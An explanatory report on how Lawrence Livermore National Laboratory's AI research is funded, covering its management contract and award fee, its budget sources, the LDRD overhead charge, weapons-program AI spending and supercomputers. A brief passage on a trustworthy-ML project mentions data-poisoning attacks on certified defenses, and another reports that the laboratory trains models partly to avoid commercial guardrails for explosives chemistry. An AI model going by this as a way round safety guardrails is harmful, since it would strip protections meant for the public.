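# How Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's AI research is funded

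## The laboratory, its contractor and its budget

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) is a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, founded in 1952. Its scientists design warheads, and because the United States no longer tests them, they also have to show by calculation and experiment that the ones in the stockpile still work. The laboratory has built up research in lasers, supercomputing, materials and biology around that work. It had 9,340 employees at the start of October 2025, according to its *Lab at a Glance* (2025).

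Much of this work now uses artificial intelligence. LLNL keeps special-purpose AI computers next to its simulation machines, and a partnership that used the laboratory's mix of AI and physics-based modelling produced three cancer drug candidates now in early clinical trials. Other LLNL researchers study trustworthy machine learning, which means making AI systems reliable, robust, secure and accurate in reporting their own uncertainty. The money for this work comes from an internal charge on the laboratory's other programs, from nuclear weapons and nonproliferation budgets, from federal science programs and from outside sponsors. Nearly all of it originates in Congress and eventually reaches a private company.

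### Who decides what

The federal government owns LLNL, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has custody of it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees the laboratory through a field office. Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC (LLNS) runs the laboratory day to day under a management and operating contract and employs its staff.

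Contracts of this kind go back to the Manhattan Project, when the Army Corps of Engineers used them to attract scientists, and Congress wrote the model into law in 1946. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* describes an arrangement in which the government sets the program objectives and the contractor does the work, using the methods of private business.

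Congress votes money by program, with separate sums for a particular warhead, simulation and fusion experiments, for example. Apart from some construction projects, it does not vote a sum for LLNL itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the other Department of Energy (DOE) offices then decide which site gets which task, and the laboratory's contractor, LLNS, has no work in areas where they assign none. In fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, NNSA neither tasked nor funded the company under one of its five nuclear security objectives, according to NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

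LLNS decides how to do the work and whom to hire for it, but some subcontracts need NNSA's consent. NNSA also reviews the company's proposals for extra pay and benefits. In the same report, it complained that the proposals lacked proper cost analyses and that LLNS was slow to answer questions about them.

The company has the most freedom over Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), research that the laboratory chooses itself and funds with a percentage charge on its other work. However, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fiscal Year 2026 DOE/NNSA Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* requires LLNS to align these "discretionary investments" with DOE and NNSA priorities.

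LLNL's senior managers set the wider research investment strategy. For FY2026 they directed it at goals for the next five to seven years, which they had matched to NNSA's plans (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The company's board of governors oversees the managers, and external review committees report to DOE and NNSA on the quality of the research. In FY2025 those committees "consistently affirmed" the research's relevance and impact, but their verdict carries less weight because board members sit on the committees.

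### The contractor and its contract

LLNS's only business is running LLNL. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* lists its members as Bechtel National, the University of California, Babcock and Wilcox, and Amentum. The laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026) lists the nuclear company Babcock and Wilcox under its newer name, BWXT. Battelle, a research nonprofit, takes part as a subcontractor. The membership has changed little since the start. A 2007 University of California guide for its faculty lists the engineering firm Washington Group International where Amentum is now. On the 2025 board, the university held the chair and three of the six executive governorships, Bechtel held two and Amentum one.

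The laboratory's director, who sets its scientific strategy, is also president of LLNS, the company whose fee depends on NNSA's opinion of it. Kimberly Budil, a physicist, took both posts on 2 March 2021 (*Kim Budil Named LLNL Director*, 2021). She signed the FY2026 performance plan as company president in April 2026 and was still director when Haelle interviewed her that June (Haelle, *Kim Budil*, 2026).

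NNSA awarded the contract in May 2007, and LLNS took over that October. The original terms allowed the contract to run until September 2027 at the latest, according to a copy of the federal contract record at HigherGov, a procurement-tracking service. LLNS had to earn some of those years through good performance. Exchange Monitor's *GAO Raises Questions About Award Term Exceptions for LANL, LLNL Contractors* (2014) reported criticism of NNSA for granting extra years at Livermore and at Los Alamos, its sister laboratory, when the contractors had not met the requirements. By 2024 the contract was due to end in September 2026.

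NNSA then extended the contract without a competition. Six of its eight big site contracts were about to expire in 2026 and 2027, and it wanted to space the competitions two years apart so that bidders could assemble good management teams and its own staff could handle the work. NNSA also argued that a new contractor would bring cost and risk without meaningful improvement, according to the summary in HigherGov's *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition LLNL MO Contract Extension* (2024), which values the extra years to 2032 at about $26.2 billion. Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, said in mid-November 2024 that a deal felt close, according to Salem's *NNSA ‘working on’ LLNL contract extension* (2024). NNSA completed the extension on 21 November. Hruby is now an advisory governor on the LLNS board.

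NNSA and the University of California give the contract's new end date as 30 September 2031, with an option to extend to 30 September 2032. But DOE's contract list of 7 July 2026 still has 30 September 2026 as both the current and the latest possible end date.

The most likely explanation is that nobody at DOE updated the row. The same date appears in the January edition of the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), more than a year after the extension. DOE staff did enter a new contractor for another laboratory between January and July. NNSA also extended the contract for its Kansas City plant under the same policy, and DOE's entry for that plant shows the later date. NNSA signed the contract, so 2031 is the date to use.

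### The yearly rating

The contract is cost-plus-award-fee, which means the government covers the cost of running the laboratory and pays LLNS a fee that depends on a yearly rating. NNSA first issues a plan that sets six goals and assigns a sum of money to each. It gives feedback twice during the year, and LLNS submits a self-assessment at the end. NNSA then rates performance on each goal on a five-step scale, from Unsatisfactory, which earns none of the sum, to Excellent, which earns 91% to 100% of it. A single NNSA official sets the final fee unilaterally, though LLNS may ask for a meeting to make its case.

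For FY2025, LLNS received an overall rating of Excellent and 91% of the available fee, the lowest score that still counts as Excellent. The fee available across the six goals totaled $51.1 million, so LLNS earned about $46.5 million.

| Goal | FY2025 fee at risk | Share earned | FY2026 fee at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $20.4M | 93% | $23.9M |
| Global nuclear security | $5.1M | 95% | $6.0M |
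| Science and technology | $5.1M | 98% | $6.0M |
| Safety, security and business operations | $7.7M | 76% | $9.0M |
| Construction and infrastructure | $5.1M | 90% | $6.0M |
| Leadership | $7.7M | 95% | $9.0M |
| Total | $51.1M | 91% | $59.8M |

The company performed best in science. It lost more money on operations than on any other goal, about $1.8 million, after NNSA found problems with security and the tracking of nuclear material.

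The FY2026 plan ties 40% of the fee NNSA pays LLNS to nuclear weapons and 10% to science and technology. One of the science goal's three objectives concerns LDRD. In another, NNSA asks for high-impact technologies, "including the exploration, expansion, and implementation of artificial intelligence applications", so part of the fee is, on paper, for doing more with AI.

Little of LLNS's fee depends on AI. If neglecting AI lowered its science score from 98% to 76%, the bottom of the Very Good band, the company would lose about $1.3 million, or 2% of the year's fee. AI alone is very unlikely to cause that drop, since NNSA judges the objectives together and AI is one clause in one of them. The plan also contains eight "key outcomes", specific results that LLNS must deliver, most of them by a fixed date. All eight concern weapons work or construction.

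However, AI work also earns credit well outside the science goal. In the FY2025 report, NNSA praised LLNS under the weapons goal for progress on a dedicated AI system that will eventually move to the classified network, and for using machine learning to screen binders for explosives. Under infrastructure, it praised "Bernie AI", a tool for planning building work. Ratings may also matter to the company beyond the year's fee, because NNSA says it will revise its timetable of competitions if a contractor's performance changes, and keeping a contract worth billions a year matters much more than gaining a few rating points.

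Still, the fee seems to have little influence on AI research, because it goes to the company and does not pay for projects. A manager who wants to start an AI project needs a program willing to fund it. The pressure the fee does exert favours using AI over studying whether it can be trusted. The FY2026 plan has nothing on reliability or robustness. The FY2025 report comes closest to covering these topics in two passages under global nuclear security, where NNSA credited LLNS with better estimates of uncertainty in a nonproliferation model and with a method that "transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks".

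The FY2026 evaluation period ended on 30 September 2026. NNSA dated its previous report 12 December, so the new rating should come in mid-December 2026 if NNSA keeps to the same timetable.

### Four ways to count the budget

LLNL received $3.706 billion in FY2025. Nearly two thirds came from Defense Programs, the part of NNSA that looks after the warheads.

| Source | FY2025 funding | Share |
|---|---|---|
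| NNSA Defense Programs | $2,384M | 64% |
| DOE science and energy offices | $394M | 11% |
| Department of Defense | $380M | 10% |
| NNSA nonproliferation and counterterrorism | $267M | 7% |
| NNSA safeguards and security | $175M | 5% |
| Non-federal and other | $89M | 2% |
| Department of Homeland Security | $17M | under 1% |

Of the science and energy money, $118 million came from DOE's Office of Science, $223 million from DOE's applied energy offices and $53 million from elsewhere in the department. The "other" row includes $38 million from contractors at other DOE sites.

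Official documents also give smaller totals. The lowest, $2.81 billion, comes from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). That figure counts only the department's own budget authority, which is the permission Congress gives it to commit money, so it excludes the Pentagon's $380 million and the other outside money.

That explains only about half of the difference. By LLNL's own count, NNSA and the other DOE offices supplied roughly $3.22 billion, about $400 million more than DOE's tables assign to the laboratory. The gap probably includes money from earlier years, which DOE leaves out of the tables, and money that DOE had not yet assigned to any site, since it put $2.45 billion of its FY2025 budget under an "undesignated" heading. The mismatch is proportionally largest for civilian research. DOE's tables show $56 million from the Office of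 Science, roughly half of the $118 million in LLNL's figures, and about $89 million from the applied energy offices, compared with $223 million in LLNL's figures.

A third total, $3.45 billion, is what LLNL spent on operations during the year. This differs from what it received because a laboratory can receive money in one year and spend it in a later one. For example, LLNL received $17 million for Homeland Security work in FY2025 and spent $23 million. The last figure, $2.99 billion, is the LDRD cost base, which includes only the costs on which the laboratory levies the LDRD charge.

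LLNL's DOE funding fell to $2.65 billion in FY2026, according to the department's budget tables. The president's request for FY2027 would raise it by 21%, to $3.20 billion. Weapons work accounts for almost all of the increase, while Office of Science funding would fall from $51 million to $38 million. The tables divide LLNL's money into dozens of program lines, some as small as $12,000, but none is for AI.

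## Research the laboratory chooses for itself

LLNL can fund its scientists' ideas for AI projects through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), without waiting for a line in the federal budget. LDRD supported 247 projects in FY2025 at a cost of $176.8 million. According to LLNL's *Internal Investments*, the program is for research that is "too new or too high-risk" for existing programs to fund. Congress does not fund LDRD separately, so all the money comes from the charge on LLNL's other work.

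### How the charge works

In the early Cold War, before DOE existed, the Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the laboratories and let them spend some money on their own ideas so that they could keep good scientists and react quickly to discoveries. DOE turned this practice into a formal program in 1985 and renamed it LDRD in 1991, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

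Congress has changed the maximum LDRD rate several times. It was 6% at first, 4% in FY2000, 6% again the next year and 8% from FY2006. Overhead took up some of the increase to 8%, because congressional negotiators also told DOE to start charging LDRD projects for general overhead. Congress later barred the nuclear weapons laboratories from spending LDRD money on that overhead, first as a trial and then permanently in the defense act for FY2023.

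Since the defense act for FY2016, the law has set an LDRD range of 5% to 7% for these laboratories. LLNL therefore has to run an LDRD program of at least the minimum size, whether or not its sponsors want to pay for it. The upper limit is less clear, because DOE's list of LDRD laws also includes a 6% ceiling from 2014 that covers contractor-run laboratories in general. None of the 17 laboratories with LDRD programs charged more than 6% in FY2025, so 6% is probably the limit in practice. LLNL had the highest rate, at 5.92%.

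LLNL calculates the charge from its cost base, which is what it spends on operations and equipment, minus LDRD itself, large construction projects and some exempt items. It adds the LDRD percentage to the cost of each piece of work in the base, so a sponsor whose work cost $1 million in FY2025 paid roughly $59,000 on top. The charges go into an overhead pool, where money from a warhead program mixes with money from civilian energy research. LLNL uses that pool to pay for the projects it has chosen.

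In FY2025 the base was $2,985.7 million, and 5.92% of it, or $176.8 million, went to LDRD. NNSA's work made up 78% of the base. If every sponsor paid the same rate, NNSA supplied about $138 million of the LDRD money and the Defense Department about $20 million.

| Sponsor | Cost base, FY2025 | Share of base | Estimated LDRD contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | $2,333.4M | 78% | $138.2M |
| Department of Defense | $331.1M | 11% | $19.6M |
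| DOE Office of Science | $86.0M | 3% | $5.1M |
| Other DOE offices | $126.4M | 4% | $7.5M |
| Department of Homeland Security | $20.7M | 1% | $1.2M |
| Other outside sponsors | $88.1M | 3% | $5.2M |
| Total | $2,985.7M | 100% | $176.8M |

When Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) pays for a study of AI safety, most of the money comes from nuclear security budgets, even if nobody in the nuclear security programs asked for it.

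### Five types of project

LLNL divides the money among five types of project, which differ in purpose, length and size. The counts and shares below come from its *LDRD FY25 Program Overview*. The averages are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

| Type | Purpose | Projects | Share of money | Average for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory Research | Address a specific research problem or strengthen a core skill | 159 | 51% | $570,000 |
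| Strategic Initiative | Make major progress on a mission problem with a multidisciplinary team | 20 | 38% | $3.4M |
| Lab-wide | Do unconventional basic research | 43 | 8% | $330,000 |
| Disruptive Research | Pursue ideas that could overturn a field's assumptions | 8 | 2% | $440,000 |
| Feasibility Study | Find out whether a new approach can work | 17 | 1% | $100,000 |

Feasibility studies last one year and can start mid-year when a new problem comes up. The other types can run for up to three years.

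A Strategic Initiative costs about as much as six Exploratory Research projects. The 20 initiatives LLNL chose for FY2025 therefore took almost two fifths of the budget, while the much larger group of Exploratory Research projects took only half. LLNL's *Program Description* gives almost the same total for FY2024 but a slightly different mix, with 34 feasibility studies, twice as many as the next year, and nine fewer Exploratory Research projects.

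Some of the money leaves Livermore. In FY2025, 75 projects passed part of their funding to outside collaborators, who came from 73 institutions.

### How a proposal gets funded

The process begins with the senior managers' investment strategy, which LLNL updates every year under Patricia Falcone, its deputy director for science and technology. LLNL then calls for proposals. Applicants use the strategy to explain how their research fits at least one priority. Each investment area has a contact who advises applicants on this fit and advises the senior leaders on what the priorities should be.

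LLNL's program managers and scientific leaders spend a combined 3,000 hours reviewing all the proposals. They judge the likely impact, the technical content and the plan for carrying out the work. The laboratory calls this peer review, although the reviewers it describes are its own leaders. Using internal reviewers probably helps projects that a program might later adopt, and may hurt ideas that no program wants.

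Elizabeth Wheeler directs LDRD day to day, and Falcone and the laboratory's director, Kimberly Budil, oversee it. In its description of the process, LLNL does not name one person who makes the final selection. NNSA must then concur before work starts. The U.S. Department of Energy describes this step as a check that each project complies with department policy, so the scientific judgment stays mostly with LLNL. Senior staff review the projects again during the work, and NNSA covers LDRD under the science goal in its yearly rating of the contractor.

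Lawrence Livermore's senior leadership team made AI one of three focus areas for FY2027, which began in October 2026. The other two are high-energy-density science, which includes fusion, and advanced materials and manufacturing. The laboratory's *LLNL 2026 Investment Strategy for Science and Technology* (2026) lists three goals for AI: better machine learning algorithms, "trustworthy and safe AI systems", and automation for experiments and manufacturing.

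The year before, in its strategy for FY2026 proposals, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had already made advancing the use of AI part of its overall objective and promised additional investment in AI safety and security.

It is hard to tell how much money these statements lead to, because the new strategy sets no amount for AI, let alone for trustworthy AI. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Focus Areas* also lists the same three topics as ones that earlier LDRD support has helped develop. A researcher who wants to work on AI safety can at least cite the strategy when applying for funding, but still has to compete with everyone who wants to use AI for fusion or materials.

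### What LDRD has paid for in AI

Four projects illustrate the range. LLNL's project numbers show the starting year and the type, so 20-ERD-014 is an Exploratory Research project that began in FY2020. The published accounts of these four projects do not include their costs.

**Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning (20-ERD-014).** This project is the clearest case of LDRD paying for AI safety research. Machine learning models often behave unpredictably when the data they are used on differs from their training data. An attacker may have altered an input, or it may have ordinary corruption, such as noise in an image. Kailkhura's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an attempt to give mathematical guarantees against both.

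The team worked on certification, which means proving that a trained model is robust. A typical certificate guarantees that changing an input by less than a certain amount will not alter the model's answer. The team also worked on "assured design", which means training a model so that such a proof is possible. At the start, Kailkhura had also planned statistical methods for examining and debugging trained models.

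The main results were new algorithms and many papers from 2020 to 2022. One paper described an automated way to calculate robustness guarantees, so that the calculation could scale to larger models. Another found that compressing a neural network can make it more robust to unfamiliar data. A third described a way to certify the decisions of systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) against attackers who tamper with the training data.

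The final report goes too far when it says this work paved the way to models that are "foolproof to intentional perturbations". A certificate covers only the kind and size of change it was calculated for. One of the project's own papers examines how well one family of certified defenses holds up when an attacker poisons the training data. In *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, a 2023 talk labeled "SafeML LDRD", Kailkhura still called existing AI techniques "quite brittle".

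Three years of funding at the FY2025 average for Exploratory Research would total about $1.7 million. This is only a rough estimate of the project's cost, but it suggests that LLNL can produce a lot of published safety research for half of what one Strategic Initiative costs per year.

**Designing Asynchronous Circuits for Dynamic Machine Learning Adaptation (22-DR-009)** was a Disruptive Research project that began in FY2022 and focused on computer chips. Most chips use a clock signal to coordinate their operations, which limits their speed and uses power. The team designed a chip without a clock for neural networks that adapt by themselves when data or operating conditions change.

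Wheeler (2026) reports in *FY25 LDRD Project Accomplishments* that the design was four to five times better in energy efficiency and performance than an equivalent clocked design. The system also had to recognize the conditions it was in and pick a suitable model. It picked correctly 93% of the time, and the chosen models classified images with an average accuracy of 85%.

The project relates to trustworthy machine learning because a drone or sensor has to keep working when conditions change. Some of the project's papers address this more directly, including one Kailkhura co-wrote on the robustness of neural image compression. But 85% accuracy is far from the strong assurance that Kailkhura's report says LLNL's critical applications need, and the project offered no certificates.

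**Project DarkStar (21-SI-006)** was a Strategic Initiative that began in FY2021 under the physicist Jon Belof. Its researchers studied ways to control how materials deform under shock and used machine learning to improve shaped charges, which are explosives that manipulate metal, according to the laboratory's *Program Accomplishments*.

The work led to the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), a set of AI agents that automate much of the design of fusion targets, the tiny fuel capsules that LLNL's lasers compress. In a demonstration, a language model fine-tuned on the manual for LLNL's physics code took a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule and a request in plain English. It wrote the simulation's input files, ran thousands of variations and produced a new target design.

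One agent proposes designs and another manages the jobs on two supercomputers, El Capitan and a smaller related machine, Tuolumne. A single study typically runs tens of thousands of simulations. The team then uses the results to train a faster model that immediately shows a designer how changing the capsule's shape would affect the implosion. Belof expects that designers could eventually pursue hundreds or thousands of concepts at a time instead of three or four. So far, the laboratory reports only a design from simulations and does not mention a test with the lasers.

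Advanced Simulation and Computing, an NNSA weapons program, has taken over funding this work from LDRD. LLNL still features MADA in its LDRD report because the lab credits LDRD with any achievement that depended critically on at least one LDRD project.

LLNL's 2026 strategy gives **Foundation Learning AI for Synthesis Knowledge (FLASK)**, a project led by Brian Van Essen, as its example of LDRD work on AI, but does not include the project's number, type or dates. The team is building a large AI model and a system of agents to discover molecules, especially energetic ones such as explosives, and to plan how to make them. It can now run trained models across all of El Capitan and has contributed to the AI software for the machine's AMD chips.

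Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says the team trains or retrains its own models partly because guardrails on commercial models prevent their use in critical programs. The laboratory has good reason to want models without those guardrails, since designing explosives is part of its job. But it is using LDRD money to build such models for chemistry under the same strategy in which it promises safe AI.

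### Why nobody can add up the AI total

LLNL sorts its LDRD spending into 11 research categories, and AI is not one of them. Four are mission areas, such as nuclear deterrence, and seven are "core competencies", such as lasers and bioscience. The closest match is High-Performance Computing, Simulation, and Data Science, but that category also includes computing research unrelated to AI. AI work on fusion, materials or explosives can be classified under those subjects instead.

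Counting the projects with AI in their titles would not solve the problem either, because it would miss projects such as DarkStar. A project on 3D-printed membranes for artificial kidneys (22-DR-003) led to talks on machine learning for materials, which Wheeler lists among its results. To count such a project, someone would have to decide what fraction of it is AI and find its budget, which the project report does not give. Comparisons over time are also difficult because LLNL used 18 categories in FY2024.

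LLNL could fairly easily publish a useful estimate by asking project leaders roughly how much of their work is on AI. It could also ask how much of that work is research on making AI trustworthy and how much simply uses AI.

### The dispute over the "tax"

The main political objection to LDRD is that it lets laboratories spend money for purposes Congress did not approve it for. In their report on the FY2001 budget, House appropriators complained that the charge was deducted from every program's funding first, which gave LDRD "completely protected" funding at the expense of everything else. They wanted DOE to request LDRD money openly in each program's budget. The final agreement with the Senate instead allowed a 6% charge and required a yearly financial report.

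In 2003 the House committee again took up the subject, accepting that discretionary research was valuable and helped the laboratories attract talent but objecting to how DOE levied what the committee called the LDRD "tax". Laboratory directors could pool defense and civilian money "at will", although Congress keeps the two apart and does not easily move funds between them. The committee saw separate LDRD accounts for the two as the only obvious remedy, but it was not yet ready to order them.

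The committee also objected to charging other agencies for LDRD. Congress had asked DOE to affirm each year that LDRD work paid for by another agency benefited that agency's programs and was consistent with the law that appropriated the money. DOE responded by adding a paragraph to its standard paperwork stating that an agency acknowledged both points by sending money. The committee called this "too facile". Its investigators had found that only slightly more than half of the agencies could reliably certify that the spending was consistent with their appropriations. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

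DOE still uses much the same system. Each proposal to a federal sponsor must state how much money the project will raise for LDRD, and the sponsor accepts the terms by paying. In December 2003, DOE sent its policies to the chief financial officers of the agencies concerned. The energy secretary also signs an affirmation each year, and each laboratory checks that its LDRD projects are relevant to the customers who paid for them.

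The notices answer the complaint that sponsors might not know what they are paying for. They give sponsors little choice, however, because an agency that needs LLNL's facilities cannot refuse the charge and take its work to an ordinary contractor. The secretary's yearly affirmation adds almost no evidence, since the secretary bases it on the acknowledgments that agencies give when they agree to pay. The version Chris Wright signed for FY2025 covers only benefit to the sponsors' programs. The claim that the spending is consistent with their appropriations appears in the summary of the U.S. Department of Energy report but not in his statement.

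The relevance check is also easy to pass. DOE uses three broad categories (defense, non-defense and homeland security), and one project can count as relevant to all of them. For example, Wheeler's report justifies the artificial kidney project by both DOE's energy and environmental missions and the army's need for portable dialysis machines. Both claims may be true, but a laboratory is unlikely ever to fail a check with categories this broad.

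None of this separates defense money from civilian money, so the committee's first objection still stands. At LLNL, however, little civilian money could end up paying for weapons research. By the estimates above, DOE's offices outside NNSA contributed at most about $13 million in FY2025, compared with $158 million from NNSA and the Defense Department. Defense money is more likely to pay for civilian science than civilian money is to pay for weapons research.

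Supporters of LDRD can also point out that, for a charge of about 6%, the program accounted for 38% of LLNL's journal articles in FY2025 and supported 55% of its postdoctoral researchers. The comparison somewhat favors LDRD because many of the laboratory's other programs do not publish openly. The recruitment figures are stronger evidence. That year, 48 postdocs with LDRD support joined the permanent staff, about three quarters of all the postdocs who did.

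Congress seems to have accepted the arrangement. DOE's list of LDRD laws includes no requirement for separate accounts, and the FY2016 defense act gave the weapons laboratories their first guaranteed minimum for LDRD.

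## Money from the nuclear weapons and nonproliferation programs

LDRD funds projects for at most three years, so an AI project that runs longer needs another sponsor with a use for it. For the agents that design fusion targets, that sponsor is Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), the NNSA program that pays for weapons simulation codes and the supercomputers that run them. ASC provided LLNL with $297.4 million in FY2025 and $238.2 million in FY2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table*. The president requested $233.3 million for FY2027.

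### What ASC buys

ASC's main products are "integrated design codes", which describe a whole nuclear weapon mathematically. Scientists combine them with experimental data to study new designs, investigate defects and prepare the yearly assessment of the stockpile for the president and Congress. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* divides the program into seven parts. Its figures cover every site in the country that does ASC work.

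| ASC subprogram | What it pays for | FY2026 | 2025 reconciliation law | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Codes | Full-weapon simulation codes | $181.9M | – | $184.8M |
| Physics and Engineering Models | Models and databases that the codes use | $109.5M | – | $110.8M |
| Verification and Validation | Checks on codes and models | $74.5M | – | $75.1M |
| Computational Systems and Software Environment | Supercomputers and their software | $258.6M | $9.0M | $263.7M |
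| Facility Operations and User Support | Power, space, networks and support staff | $221.5M | – | $222.4M |
| Capabilities for Nuclear Intelligence | Help with assessing foreign weapons | $20.0M | – | $23.0M |
| Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security | AI for weapons work | – | $106.0M | $30.0M |
| Total | | $866.0M | $115.0M | $909.8M |

The supercomputers that DOE lists for Livermore account for about $31 million, or 13%, of the ASC money requested for the laboratory in FY2027. The rest has to cover the codes, the models, the operation of the computer center and the staff.

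### How AI enters weapons work

One common use of AI is to replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation, like the one the fusion target team trains on its simulation results. A designer can then try thousands of variations and run the full simulation only on the most promising ones.

The approximation reproduces any errors in the simulation and adds its own, which tend to grow when a designer uses it for cases very different from the training examples. These errors are a problem because nobody can check the results by exploding a weapon.

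ASC's verification and validation subprogram already pays people to find errors in simulations. Verification means checking that a code solves its equations precisely, and validation means comparing its results with real observations. A neural network that imitates a code must also be compared with the code itself. DOE's description of the subprogram does not mention AI, but the subprogram is probably the most natural place in the weapons budget for research on trustworthy machine learning. Its FY2027 request is two and a half times the request for the AI subprogram.

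Beyond faster simulation, NNSA wants that AI subprogram, Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security, to speed up the design, manufacture and certification of weapons and to help discover materials. It also plans "secure and trusted AI infrastructure" and AI computers that can handle classified work. "Trusted" here mainly refers to protecting secrets rather than to the accuracy of a model's answers.

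Some AI work on nuclear weapons belongs to other programs or supports more routine tasks. ASC provides computing for AI tools that analyze data such as CT scans of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. NNSA's Engineering program uses machine learning to index old weapons records, including paper, film and microfiche, so that scientists can search them.

### How the money reaches Livermore

Congress handles NNSA's budget request in two bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The armed services committees write a defense bill that authorizes spending and sets policy. The appropriations committees write the energy and water bill, which provides the money.

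The money can arrive late. President Trump signed the FY2026 energy and water bill on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). But weapons money does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so LLNL can carry some of it forward.

After NNSA divides the money among its sites, it gives LLNS a work authorization, which sets out the tasks, their budget and their schedule. LLNL's scientists can propose work and help plan it, but an AI project that ASC pays for has to serve a task that NNSA has accepted. This is the main difference from LDRD, where the laboratory chooses the projects.

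LLNL's share of the national ASC budget would fall from 35% in FY2025 to 26% under the FY2027 request. Most of the drop in FY2026 came from El Capitan, LLNL's largest supercomputer, for which NNSA made a final equipment payment of $51.3 million in FY2025. Excluding the listed computers, LLNL's ASC funding would still fall, from about $223 million in FY2025 to $202 million under the FY2027 request. The laboratory's simulation program would therefore not share in the 24% increase in LLNL's overall weapons funding in FY2027.

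### How much of it is for AI

The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes an AI crosscut, a budget table that adds up AI and machine learning spending across the department's offices. The NNSA totals below come from that table and include spending on commercial AI tools for office use as well as research.

| NNSA account | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
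|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons Activities | $118.3M | $219.8M | $161.6M |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | $47.9M | $51.5M | $52.4M |
| Naval Reactors | $9.4M | $11.3M | $10.7M |
| Total | $175.6M | $282.6M | $224.7M |

Congress also provided $115 million for AI in nuclear security through the 2025 reconciliation law, a large tax and spending act separate from the yearly budget bills. NNSA assigned all of it to ASC, with $106 million for the new AI subprogram and $9 million for computing systems. This money paid for the first year of the subprogram's pilot projects. Regular funding would begin with the $30 million requested for FY2027, and NNSA plans to spend about $80 million a year from FY2028 to FY2031.

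The crosscut's $219.8 million for FY2026 probably includes the reconciliation money, though this is unclear. Weapons AI spending rose by $101.5 million that year, close to the $106 million for the new subprogram, which had no regular funding at the time. If the crosscut leaves out the $115 million, NNSA must be planning a deep cut to its other weapons AI in FY2027, even as it says it will extend the pilot projects.

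On the other hand, DOE labels the column "enacted", and in its weapons budget it leaves reconciliation money out of the column of the same name. Adding the two figures to get $334.8 million may therefore count the same money twice.

DOE does not break down any of these AI figures by laboratory, so LLNL's share can only be guessed. LLNL would receive about 10% of all weapons money under the FY2027 request. The same share of weapons AI spending would be about $17 million. If AI money instead followed LLNL's 26% share of ASC, the figure would be about $41 million.

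Even that range could be wrong, because AI money need not go to the same laboratories as simulation money. The largest AI computer purchase in the FY2027 weapons research request is $70 million for secure computing at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a DOE science laboratory in Washington state. That is more than twice the regular request for the AI subprogram, so some of the money must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the remaining reconciliation funds.

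### Who pays for the computers

El Capitan is the clearest example of weapons money supporting AI at LLNL. Its equipment cost $620.4 million, which NNSA paid from its weapons budget over several years.

NNSA has been alternating its largest supercomputers between Los Alamos and Livermore. Crossroads went to Los Alamos, El Capitan went to Livermore, and Mission is going to Los Alamos. DOE lists Livermore's next machine as ATS-6, with a planned equipment cost of $250 million, well under half of El Capitan's. Spending on it would start at $2 million in FY2026, rise to $8 million in FY2027, and peak at $91 million in FY2029. LLNL's ASC funding will therefore probably climb again later in the decade, even if NNSA gives the lab's scientists no more work.

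A computer built for weapons simulations can also train AI models because both jobs need enormous numbers of calculations done in parallel. El Capitan's AMD chips, for example, can run both physics codes and neural networks. NNSA has limited control over what its computers can do because it depends on commercial technology, and the Department of Energy warns that the computer industry is moving away from the needs of scientific simulation toward larger consumer markets.

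Some AI research at LLNL is much cheaper than it would be elsewhere because a team that gets time on El Capitan does not have to raise the money to build a comparable machine. A project's own budget therefore probably understates what the research costs the government.

El Capitan is primarily for classified weapons work at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three NNSA weapons laboratories. Some AI researchers also get time on it, including the fusion target team and the FLASK chemistry team, but both projects have obvious uses in weapons work. Their access is therefore not evidence that a team studying AI safety for its own sake could get time too.

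Tuolumne, a smaller version of El Capitan, is for unclassified work. ASC contributes $17 million from the weapons budget through FY2028, and NNSA's nonproliferation research program and an LLNS overhead pool pay the rest. A sponsor may therefore help pay for the machine even if it has no budget line for supercomputers.

This arrangement probably gives researchers outside the weapons program a better claim to time on Tuolumne than on El Capitan. It also suits work with university partners, who often lack security clearances. NNSA plans a similar arrangement for the next generation of supercomputers, with $10 million in FY2030 for an unclassified companion to ATS-6.

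### Nonproliferation and the risks of AI

NNSA's nonproliferation budget is much smaller than its weapons budget, but a larger share of it goes to AI. Under the FY2027 request, about 2.2% of the nonproliferation account and 0.6% of the weapons account would go to AI.

The two most relevant programs at LLNL are nonproliferation research, which provided $102.0 million in FY2026, and counterterrorism and counterproliferation, which provided $98.1 million. The nonproliferation research program develops ways to detect foreign weapons work and nuclear explosions. Its AI projects across the national laboratories use large datasets to look for signs of weapons development and to monitor foreign stockpiles.

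Uncertainty matters a great deal in this work because it is dangerous for a model either to miss a hidden weapons program or to confidently report one that does not exist. Researchers also have few real examples on which to train or test a model. The better uncertainty estimates that NNSA praised in its FY2025 evaluation of LLNS address part of this problem.

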